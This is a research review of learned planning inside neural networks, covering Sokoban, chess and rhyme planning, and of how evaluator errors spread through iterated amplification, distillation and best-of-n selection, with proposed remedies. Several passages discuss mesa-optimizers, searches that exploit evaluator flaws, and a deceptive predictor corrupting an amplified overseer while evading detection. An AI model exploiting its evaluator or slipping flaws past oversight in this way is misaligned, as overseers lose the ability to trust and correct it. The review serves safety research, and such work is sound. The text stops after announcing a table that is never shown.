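In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network's training levels have four boxes and four targets. Solving a level earns 10 points, and each box pushed onto a target earns 1. Pushing a box off a target loses 1 point and every step loses 0.1, so shorter solutions score higher.

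The network uses a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters. It runs its three main layers three times before each move and keeps an internal state from one move to the next. The designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave the trained network more time by showing it each level's first position six extra times before letting it move. On medium-difficulty levels, its success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. About 6.9 percent of levels went from failed to solved, and 2.2 percent went from solved to failed. Beyond 16 extra showings, the success rate fell slightly.

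The network also learned to give itself more time to search. At the start of a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, and it loses 0.1 points for each step. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 percent of these circles, so most of them probably serve to lengthen the search. The strength of the network's search therefore depends on its behavior as well as its design.

### How the network builds a plan

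Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers describe planned moves. A high number on a square of a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels hold moves for the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions.

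The network builds paths from both ends. Some of its weights put high numbers in the squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend the path from there one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two pieces meet. The weights that continue a path straight are stronger than those that make it turn, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks them.

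When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number, and the same weights that extend paths carry it back along the path. This erases the last stretch and lets another path grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at a wall positive, and the network tried to connect its path straight through the wall.

If two directions compete on the same square, their channels suppress each other, and the one with the higher value soon wins. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active and the network could not settle on one.

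To measure how much the network relies on its path channels, they then erased what these channels had stored, so that the channels could not carry a plan from one move to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. They also rewrote the path channels in 10,000 situations to point in a new direction, and the agent changed its move as intended in 88.1 percent of them.

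In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) showed that such changes can control a whole route. They designed levels that can be solved by either a short route or a long one. They altered the internal state of a similar network so that it marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent toward the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When the change concerned the path of a box, the network followed it in 56 to 81 percent of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked at most 34 percent of the time.

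The rest of the network therefore tends to carry out whatever plan the network contains, even a poor one. The network can also repair a poor plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it usually formed a better plan and followed it once they stopped interfering.

### The path that connects first

The network tends to choose short paths, which lose fewer points because every step is penalized. Its search extends paths one square at a time, so the shorter of two paths usually connects first and then suppresses the other. The numbers in the path channels don't score plans by length, and they can be as high for a long path as for a short one.

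Taufeeque and colleagues tested the effect of a path's length separately from how quickly it connects. They used a level where two paths lead from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and wrote both into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each. Both paths then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activations because of the strong straight-ahead weights, and the network deleted the shorter one. Counting only the squares along the path, this choice lowers the score by about 0.6 points. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network kept the short path.

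The network therefore selects a path more by which one connects first and most strongly than by which one has the fewest steps. In ordinary play the two criteria usually pick the same path, because no path has a head start. An imitator with the same mechanism could match an overseer who always takes the shortest path, until something gave a longer path an advantage.

The network also has an output that predicts how many more points it will collect. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this by counting the squares in its planned paths. If so, the network can estimate how its plan will affect its score, but it chooses the plan without using that estimate.

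Some of the network's choices depend on small biases in its weights. In one level, a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two paths are equally good. The network picks the path that starts downward because its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels do. This bias doesn't lower the score, so training didn't penalize it. In other levels, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan in ways that don't match the best solution. The researchers cannot yet explain these cases.

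They call the mismatch between the training reward and the network's criterion benign. That seems fair for this game, since an unnecessary step loses 0.1 points and solving the level earns 10. The longer path also won only after they planted both paths in the network, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in normal play.

A different change made the search stronger than it was in training. On levels much larger than the training ones, the numbers along a path fade before the two ends meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. With a larger increase, its plans could get stuck on wrong paths and change chaotically. This looks more like the search breaking down than like the search finding errors in the evaluator.

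### Whether the Sokoban network has an evaluator

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and compare their values. They had looked for a score attached to each plan and found none. The 2025 study suggests this is because the competition takes place square by square and doesn't need a score for a whole plan.

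Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer. They compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is. In an ICLR 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called these numbers "sort of a value function".

The qualification is reasonable. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network's preference for short paths appears only in how its search unfolds. But leakage does not depend on meeting that definition. The network selects among alternative paths using numbers that differ from the training objective, and the selected path determines the agent's moves.

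The experiment shows that training can create a planner whose selection criterion matches the training objective only under ordinary conditions. It cannot demonstrate leakage, because the network learned from points and had no overseer to imitate.

### A chess network that imitates a search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a neural network from the chess engine Leela without the engine's external search. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It learned to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run, so its overseer was a search program. It is not quite a pure imitator, because the same layers also learned to predict who would win the game.

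Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has a single winning line. Counting both players' moves, the third move in the line is the starting player's second. To test whether the network uses information about that move, they replaced its internal activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position.

The third move's destination square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Replacing the activity there in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to about 13 percent. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration. A simple probe, a small model that extracts information from a network's internal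 state, identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Their experiments followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

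Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line of play, although these were much weaker. He also examined 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one candidate. He did not identify a score that decides between them.

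Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network's calculations into simpler features and traced which ones support each candidate move. The calculations for different moves run largely in parallel. Two features give some clues about evaluation. One is active across the whole board when the network predicts a win, and the other when it predicts a loss. Both evaluate the current position as a whole rather than individual moves.

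In one position, the player can deliver checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defense around another pawn, which they present as a possible source of such mistakes. This may be an evaluator error that reaches the output, but it is a single case.

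### When later layers overrule the look-ahead

The Leela network can also favor the correct move in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the internal state after each layer into move probabilities to show which move the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which this happened.

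The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and interfering with the network's representation of future moves still affected its answer. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced the correct move with one that gave no check and captured nothing. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

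To check whether the overseer would also have played the quiet move, the researchers ran the tree search from the training process on the same positions. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's exploration went to the correct move. The network's look-ahead had therefore produced the overseer's answer, and the later layers moved the output away from it, which is the reverse of leakage.

Sandmann and colleagues also had the network predict the result of the game after each of the two moves. In 97 percent of the puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. These predictions require separate passes through the network, so they may not have been available when it chose its move. But they show that a network can evaluate the resulting positions correctly and still choose the wrong move.

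These results support the idea that a host network can learn to override its planning module. But the override here is a general preference for safe play and does not specifically detect evaluator errors. It probably helps in most games and fails when a sacrifice is correct. It might block a reckless plan with an inflated score, but it would probably miss a quiet plan with the same problem.

Networks that imitate people provide weaker evidence. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that Maia-3, which predicts human moves, relies more on its deeper attention layers when its skill setting is higher. This resembles the way human players plan further ahead as they improve, but a deeper layer does not necessarily look further ahead, and the finding does not identify an evaluator.

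Jenner and colleagues suggest look-ahead may also exist in a similar network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations, but did not test this. They also mention that researchers could reconstruct the procedure of a small network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees. A tree has only one path between any two points, so finding it does not require comparing good routes with bad ones.

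### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for a word that comes much later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model had to complete a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal state already contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". An improvising model would not need to choose a rhyme until it reached the last word.

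*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* counts a model as planning a rhyme only if the model represents the rhyme early and that representation influences the words leading up to it. An early representation alone might be information that a probe can find but the model never uses.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme concentrates at the last word of the first line and at the line break, where it was easier to read than at later positions closer to the rhyme. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama model families, the information at the line break emerged as model size increased.

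Another problem is that a flexible probe can compute the plan itself instead of reading it from the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to avoid this when reading planned routes from a language model that navigates a grid. Its probe predicts every step at once, because predicting them in order would let the early steps help determine the later ones.

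Changing the representation is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that replacing the representation of one rhyme sound with that of another changed the final word in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words before it also changed, but they did not lead strongly toward the new rhyme. Given these words without the internal change, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. They had apparently chosen a rhyme without preparing the rest of the line for it.

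*What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It reports both early representations of a rhyme and intermediate words that make the rhyme more likely. The two studies use different tests, so it is unclear how much their results conflict.

Neither study identifies an evaluator. "Rabbit" and "habit" might be competing candidates, but the model could also activate several suitable words by association and settle on one later. To show that the model contains a planning module, researchers would need to find what determines which candidate it chooses, then change the choice by altering that mechanism.

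### Signals of success in language models

Language models contain information about whether they are likely to succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer carried most of the useful information, even before the model wrote its first word. The predictions were only moderately accurate before the answer began and improved by the end of it.

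Silencing these neurons in one 7-billion-parameter model greatly reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers switched off the most important 1 percent in one layer at a time, in four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. In one of these layers, switching off the important neurons also lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points but hardly affected two tests of factual knowledge.

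Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The neurons they selected may overlap with neurons that have unusually high activity, and silencing those could harm reasoning regardless of what information they carry. The small effect on factual knowledge makes general damage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even if the signal estimates success, it may not be part of a search. The model could estimate how likely its current answer is to succeed without comparing it with alternatives. The researchers also found neurons that track how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next, and used them to guide a search outside the network. They did not show that the model uses either signal to choose among candidates internally. An experimenter could test this by raising the signal for one of two candidate answers and checking whether the model becomes more likely to choose it.

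### Does training favor inner search?

There are good reasons to doubt that training often produces a search. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of all these networks, makes small changes that reduce the loss immediately. A partly formed rule of thumb can already help, while a search seems to need candidates, scores and a way to compare them before it becomes useful. Many networks also have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a search can take.

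Some evidence supports this view. Jenner and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks like Leela's tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method.

Part of the objection does not hold for the Sokoban network, because its planner consists of parts that could each have helped before the others existed. Extending a path by one square is useful when a box is already close to its target, and a negative number at a wall can prevent a wasted push even if nothing carries the number backward. The suppression between competing directions emerged after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar planning structures in four more networks they trained from different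 random starting weights. The network Bush and colleagues studied began to benefit from extra thinking time at the same time as it developed representations of plans.

The fixed number of layers is also less restrictive than it seems. The Sokoban network can continue a plan from one move to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also examined a network with no memory between moves and found that it still represented long plans, which it built up across its layers. Leela can represent several future moves in a single pass.

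A skeptic could reply that the Sokoban planner is itself a collection of specialized rules. It extends and erases paths on a grid, and nothing suggests that it could search for solutions to other problems. The thinking time it needs for a level also has little relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examines. The planner belongs somewhere in the middle of Demski's continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables.

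That reply is a convincing argument against general-purpose search, but leakage does not require such search. The route module can recommend the farm lane even if it can only plan routes.

It is less certain that imitation training favors competition between candidates. The Sokoban network learned from points rather than by imitation, and although Leela learned mainly by imitation, nobody has identified how it scores candidate moves. A more direct experiment appears feasible because Taufeeque and colleagues have published optimal solutions to Sokoban levels, which they found with A*. Researchers could train the same type of network to copy those solutions, then give a long path a head start and see whether it still beats the short one.

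## Amplified overseers and repeated distillation

A dispatcher who knows the farm lane will always count recommending it as a mistake. In amplification, the overseer consults many copies of the last imitator, so the copies' mistakes can enter the answers that the next imitator learns. The calculation of how mistakes carry over from one round to the next is the same whether the search takes place inside or outside the network. The experiments on repeated training select answers outside the network, if they select at all, so they test the effect of repeated training but not of a planning module inside the network.

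### One round

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

Suppose the dispatcher has to schedule 200 parcels. The dispatcher divides them into 20 groups of nearby addresses, asks a copy of the current imitator for the best route through each group, and combines the 20 routes into one schedule. The firm stores each parcel list with its finished schedule and, after thousands of mornings, trains a new imitator to produce the schedule directly from the list. In the next round, the dispatcher can ask copies of this imitator for whole schedules and combine them into a plan for the region.

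OpenAI describes early experiments with this procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. The training signal came only from combining small pieces, for example joining two paths into a longer one. The networks did about as well as those trained directly on the correct answers. But these problems have exact rules for combining pieces, whereas a dispatcher has to judge whether a route is good.

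### How errors spread

Suppose 1 percent of calls to the imitator return an exploiting answer, such as the farm lane. If the overseer makes 20 independent calls, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With 100 calls, it is about 63 percent. Unless the overseer catches these answers, they become part of the training targets.

A perfect imitator then reproduces the flawed schedules with no excess loss. The loss bounds don't reveal the error, because they limit how far the imitator departs from the amplified overseer, not from the dispatcher working alone. The error began as leakage in the old imitator, but by definition it isn't leakage in the new one, because it is now part of the standard the new imitator is trained to match. A developer can find it only by comparing the schedules with something other than the overseer's own, such as measured driving times.

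The 18 percent figure depends on errors being spread evenly. If they cluster, with several in the schedule for a farming district and none in most other schedules, fewer schedules are affected. Some bad answers also do little harm, since one slow lane may delay only one van, but in a long chain of reasoning one false step can ruin the result.

Let p be the share of exploiting answers, k the number of calls and c the share of bad answers that the overseer catches and corrects. If every uncaught one spoils the result, the share of spoiled results is

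1 − (1 − (1 − c)p)ᵏ ≈ k(1 − c)p

To keep this from exceeding p, the overseer can let through at most about one bad answer in k. It must therefore catch 95 percent of bad answers with 20 calls and 99 percent with 100. The new imitator may also have a planning module that adds errors of its own. The table assumes 20 calls, a starting rate of 1 percent and a module that spoils another 1 percent of answers in each round.

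| Bad answers caught | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 13% | 40% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

When every round adds new errors, catching 95 percent of errors no longer holds the rate steady, and the rate eventually reaches about 14 percent. Catching 97.5 percent keeps it near 2 percent.

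Cross-checking can easily reach such levels if the copies make independent errors. Suppose the overseer puts each question to three copies and takes the majority answer. Two or more copies are wrong only 0.03 percent of the time, so after 20 questions 0.6 percent of results are spoiled, lower than the error rate of a single call.

But the copies have the same weights and therefore the same evaluator. Every copy treats the lane as an 80 km/h road, so three copies are as likely to recommend it as one. If such shared errors make up more than about 2 percent of the bad answers, a vote among three copies misses the 95 percent target. Asking a person for help whenever copies disagree doesn't catch these errors either, because the copies agree on them.

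### Search by the overseer

An overseer can also produce exploiting answers by searching deliberately. The dispatcher might ask copies for 1,000 schedules, have other copies rate them, and choose the highest-rated one. If the raters badly overrate one schedule in a thousand on average, such a schedule wins about 63 percent of the time. Removing the planning module from the imitator would not prevent this.

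In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), William Saunders, posting as William_S, pointed out that imitation by default allows a human overseer to sample many answers, ask the copies how good each one is and keep the best. The imitator then learns to give that answer. Wei Dai objected in a comment that if the overseer searches only a little for safety reasons, the imitator should reproduce the limited search. Saunders agreed that instructions could limit the search, but thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable. Someone would also have to work out what a safe limited search is.

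Paul Christiano doubts that avoiding search is an option. He considers choosing the action with the highest estimated value a good method, and one that a system needs to compete with others. Amplification also increases any optimization the human overseers do. The evaluator's weaknesses therefore need to be fixed in any case. One reply was that search by the overseer is still likely to be safer than search by the training process, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how to generate candidates and how many to test.

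Both points seem right. A dispatcher can compare five schedules instead of 1,000 and leave out routes along unfamiliar roads, but has no such control over a planning module inside a network. Christiano mainly hopes for what he calls security amplification, in which a group of copies is harder to fool than any single copy. He acknowledges that this removes only weaknesses that came from the human. Weaknesses introduced by the learning process, such as an evaluator's misjudgment of farm lanes, remain.

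Saunders suggests making the check stricter with each new candidate. With a constant 0.1 percent chance of accepting a flawed candidate, the risk over 1,000 candidates is again 63 percent. If the chance for the i-th candidate is 0.1/i² percent instead, the total never exceeds 0.17 percent, however long the search runs. But the check on the thousandth candidate then has to be a million times as reliable as the check on the first. The idea also assumes that enough computing power exposes every flaw, which Saunders hopes is true but says still needs to be demonstrated. If the raters share a wrong belief about lanes, spending more time on rating may not help.

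### Imitation or approval

Hubinger compares imitative amplification with approval-based amplification, which trains M to maximize the approval of Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitation approaches a tree of humans who consult other humans, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Approval training approaches a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximize approval. These models might win approval with convincing but bad ideas. They might also produce good ideas that no human would have had, since people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written.

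In the discussion under an earlier post by Hubinger, Saunders argued that this difference disappears if the humans in the tree may search for the text that gets the most approval. To keep the methods distinct, the humans' instructions must forbid such searches, and it could take much work to write instructions that do this and still leave the system capable. Developers can also restrict approval training, for example by using automatic checks to discard answers outside a safe class. Saunders would use imitation wherever people can divide a problem without searching, but he worried that many problems don't allow this.

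Hubinger replied that forbidding dangerous searches would make the system less capable but not less safe. A commenter pointed out that humans told to answer only arithmetic questions would also be perfectly safe, so a claim of safety means little without a stated level of capability. Hubinger agreed but still thought a tree of carefully instructed humans was more likely to be too weak than unsafe.

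Imitation removes one search, since training no longer looks for answers that the overseer will approve, but the overseer's own search and any search inside the imitator remain. Another participant in the discussion said Christiano saw a further problem with imitation when the overseer becomes too capable for the network to copy. The network then has to leave some mistakes uncorrected, so the rate of new errors could rise from round to round instead of staying at 1 percent, as the table assumes.

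### Imperfect copies of imperfect copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He objects to inexact imitations, especially of a system already made of inexact imitations. A copy that acts like the person but is slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for the person could have any flaw that an examiner cannot see.

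The good intentions of a system's parts also do not transfer to the whole system. If trustworthy people each carry out one step of a program that none of them understands, they cannot steer what the program does.

Yudkowsky also gives an example of how hard a dangerous flaw might be to detect. In it, an amplified overseer consists of a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt its output by changing a billion of them. A dishonest predictor then needs to give false messages only a millionth of the probability. It loses about a millionth of a nat in each comparison with a real person. After a million comparisons, the odds against it have grown only 2.7-fold, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. Christiano thought a cleverer method could work with a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor.

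Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes and wanted those mistakes to make the system less competent without making it optimize for something harmful. This requires a stronger overseer that can see how a weaker model reached its answer, and ways to find the situations where a model is likely to fail badly. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He also conceded that amplification fails if well-intentioned parts together search for the wrong thing.

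A planning module changes which mistakes the copies make. Random mistakes often produce routes that look bad, and other copies rarely repeat them. The mistakes that come from a search are bad routes that look good to the evaluator all the copies share. Christiano's plan can probably tolerate many random mistakes, but it has much less protection against these.

### Game results as an outside check

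Expert iteration is a similar loop that works well in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, has a network that assigns probabilities to moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses both outputs to choose better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict the search's moves, and the next search uses the improved network. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the search to amplification and the network's training to distillation.

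Christiano and colleagues call their method closely related to expert iteration, but their method has no external reward. AlphaGo Zero has one because the rules of Go decide who won. The program uses the winner of each game "as a sample of the value", according to a passage from the AlphaGo Zero paper that fig quotes in *fig's Shortform*. Suppose the evaluator overrates a formation of stones. The search steers games toward that formation, the program loses many of them, and training lowers the estimate. A stronger search finds the error sooner and so helps to correct it, at least for positions the program reaches in self-play.

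Pure imitation has no such correction. If copies rate the lane as fast and the dispatcher accepts their rating, the next imitator learns to rate it as fast too. More search produces more schedules that use the lane, but no measurements of when the van arrives.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with an imaginary Go network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs longer. Repeatedly training a new network to copy the longer run of the previous one would work only as long as running longer still improved the moves. Without game results, nothing in the loop would show that improvement had stopped. In reply, Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for a very long time, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. He also agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable than amplification in general. Ofer, a commenter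 on his post, thought that making the distillation step safe was the hardest challenge of the approach.

### Experiments with repeated training

Repeated distillation does not usually strengthen an error by itself. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models a trait such as superstitious optimism or misalignment, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. With ordinary imitation, the traits mostly persisted or faded, in one case lasting at least 20 rounds. When the models learned from free-form documents, the trait grew noticeably in only 12 of 270 trials, and growth usually made the text less coherent.

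Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training, in which each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Each round pushed the model further in the same direction, so the traits grew reliably. They mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original weights. This supports Hubinger's preference for imitation, but the experiments test distillation without amplification, because they include no overseer who combines answers.

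Flawed training data can do much more damage. *CycleDistill* (2025) repeatedly trained translation models on their own translations. When bad or misaligned data entered in one round, scores fell by up to 30 to 40 points on chrF, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Later rounds compounded the errors, but training on accurate data could repair much of the damage.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing a question produces better answers. One model split each task and combined a second model's partial answers. An outside language model then compared the result with the second model's direct answer. The combined answer won 21.1 percent of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round on, and later about 70 to 80 percent. Distilling the first round's combined answers would therefore have trained the model mostly on answers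 worse than the direct ones.

*J-Zero* also trained a judge on pairs of answers and used its scores as rewards. The outside model had no part in this training. The labels were set in advance by how each answer was produced, so the combined answer always counted as better than the direct one, even in the early rounds when it usually wasn't. Performance rose through all ten rounds, while two rival methods peaked after two. With a fixed judge, improvement stopped after about three rounds. Chu and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to improve along with the model. However, their system learned from rewards, and its models had at most 8 billion parameters.

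Several other experiments amplify a model by taking a majority vote among its own answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), the share of correct majority labels fell from 79 to 69 to 63 percent over three rounds. The questions also got harder, and a fixed version of the model fell from 59 to 47 percent accuracy on the same sets, so compounding errors need not explain the decline. Performance eventually fell at every model size tested, but later in larger models. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority labels were only 35 percent correct by the fifth round, again with harder questions. A different cross-check also became less accurate but remained much more accurate than voting.

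Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model on a fixed set of questions and rewarded it whenever its answer matched the most common answer among its 32 attempts. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. On one large set of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers continued to help. The collapsed model gave nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns full reward because all the attempts agree.

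*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a chemistry problem, where the model's reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sucrose but its final answer was 0. All the attempts gave 0, so the vote counted it as correct. A pure imitator is less likely to collapse in this way because its training doesn't reward agreement, but a vote among its copies still can't detect an error they all make.

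Voting doesn't always become less accurate. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of a model's own labels rose steadily over three rounds. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared answers to a question with answers to a reworded version, and its labels stayed accurate while the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. Rewording probably helps when an error depends on the question's wording. It would help less with the farm lane, which has no recorded speed however the dispatcher describes it.

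Even a reliable overseer doesn't guarantee continued progress. *ReSAIL* (2026) studies agents that learn to act without extra information by copying versions of themselves that have it. Repeating this did not ensure lasting improvement, and *ReSAIL* adds training to preserve the agents' ability to use that information. An amplified overseer could face a similar problem if imitators that learn to produce whole schedules get worse at answering the smaller questions.

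*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) checked a model's answers exactly, using an interpreter for a small string-transformation language. The model improved each round by training on its own verified answers, but the gains did not accelerate. With enough attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one. The interpreter could keep wrong answers out of the training data, but this training mainly made the model better at finding answers it could already reach.

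## Ways to keep evaluator errors out of the outputs

Developers can counter evaluator errors when the search chooses a candidate, during training, at the network's output, or by inspecting the network's internals. Changing how the search chooses requires access to the candidates and their scores. Developers have that access if the search runs outside the network or if they built it into the architecture, but not if the search emerged in training and nobody has located it. Nearly all the measured gains come from searches that run outside the network.

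### Softer selection and early stopping

Since true quality often rises and then falls as a search gets stronger, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Another is to keep many candidates but choose among them less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

where rᵢ is its score. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

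*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which soft selection limits the effect of an evaluator's error. A model can give three outputs. Two are common (49 percent each), with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the third is rare (2 percent), with quality 0.4. The evaluator scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the common outputs correctly but puts the rare, bad one first. Expected quality is 0.74 for a single draw, 0.84 for the highest-scoring of four candidates and 0.47 for the highest-scoring of 100. Soft selection from 100 candidates with λ = 28 gives about 0.86, because each copy of the bad output is only 1.75 times as likely to be selected as each copy of the best one, and the sample contains about 25 times as many copies of the best.

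Softening works much less well when the evaluator hugely overrates the flaw. In the earlier case, where one candidate in a thousand scores 10 but is worth −3, soft selection from a very large pool never raises expected worth above about 0.25, compared with 2.0 for ordinary selection from 70 candidates. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem by converting scores to percentiles, so that a candidate gains nothing from the size of the evaluator's error. Soft selection on percentiles with λ = 70 does about as well as choosing the best of 70.

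The tuning method HedgeTune looks for the λ at which true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Beyond that point, favoring higher scores more strongly lowers the true reward. In one version of the experiment with a deliberately faulty evaluator, the fault affected only the top 5 percent of answers. Tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward there than ordinary best-of-n, starting from around 50 candidates. For the small reward models that made any selection harmful, the best setting was λ = 0, which means ignoring the evaluator.

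Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. This leaves only one setting to tune and comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between a high score and staying near the original model. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that soft best-of-n approximates the same ideal and, unlike ordinary best-of-n, has a proven limit on how far it can be from that ideal.

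HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration sample. The delivery firm would need the dispatcher to grade some routes, and a flaw that affects one route in a thousand would be absent from a sample of 500 about 61 percent of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating how good the best of n will be when the available reward estimates are wrong. It evaluates its rule for choosing n partly by how often the choice turns out worse than a single draw.

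Sometimes no number of candidates gives a good result. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates and errors drawn from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. The true value of the chosen candidate never rose noticeably above the average of all candidates.

### Discounting unfamiliar candidates

The route network's estimate for the lane is unreliable because the lane has no recorded speed, and that gap is visible. A search could add five minutes to the estimate for any route that uses a road with no recorded speed. The estimate for the lane would then be 14 minutes, and the search would choose the main road, at 12 minutes.

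Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, automate this kind of discount for language models. They take a reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict the activity in one of its layers, using typical answers from the language model. The prediction is accurate for familiar answers and poor for unusual ones. The search then ranks answers by

r − λ‖P − T‖²

where r is the reward model's score, T is the layer's actual activity and P is the prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the search chose among 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter model.

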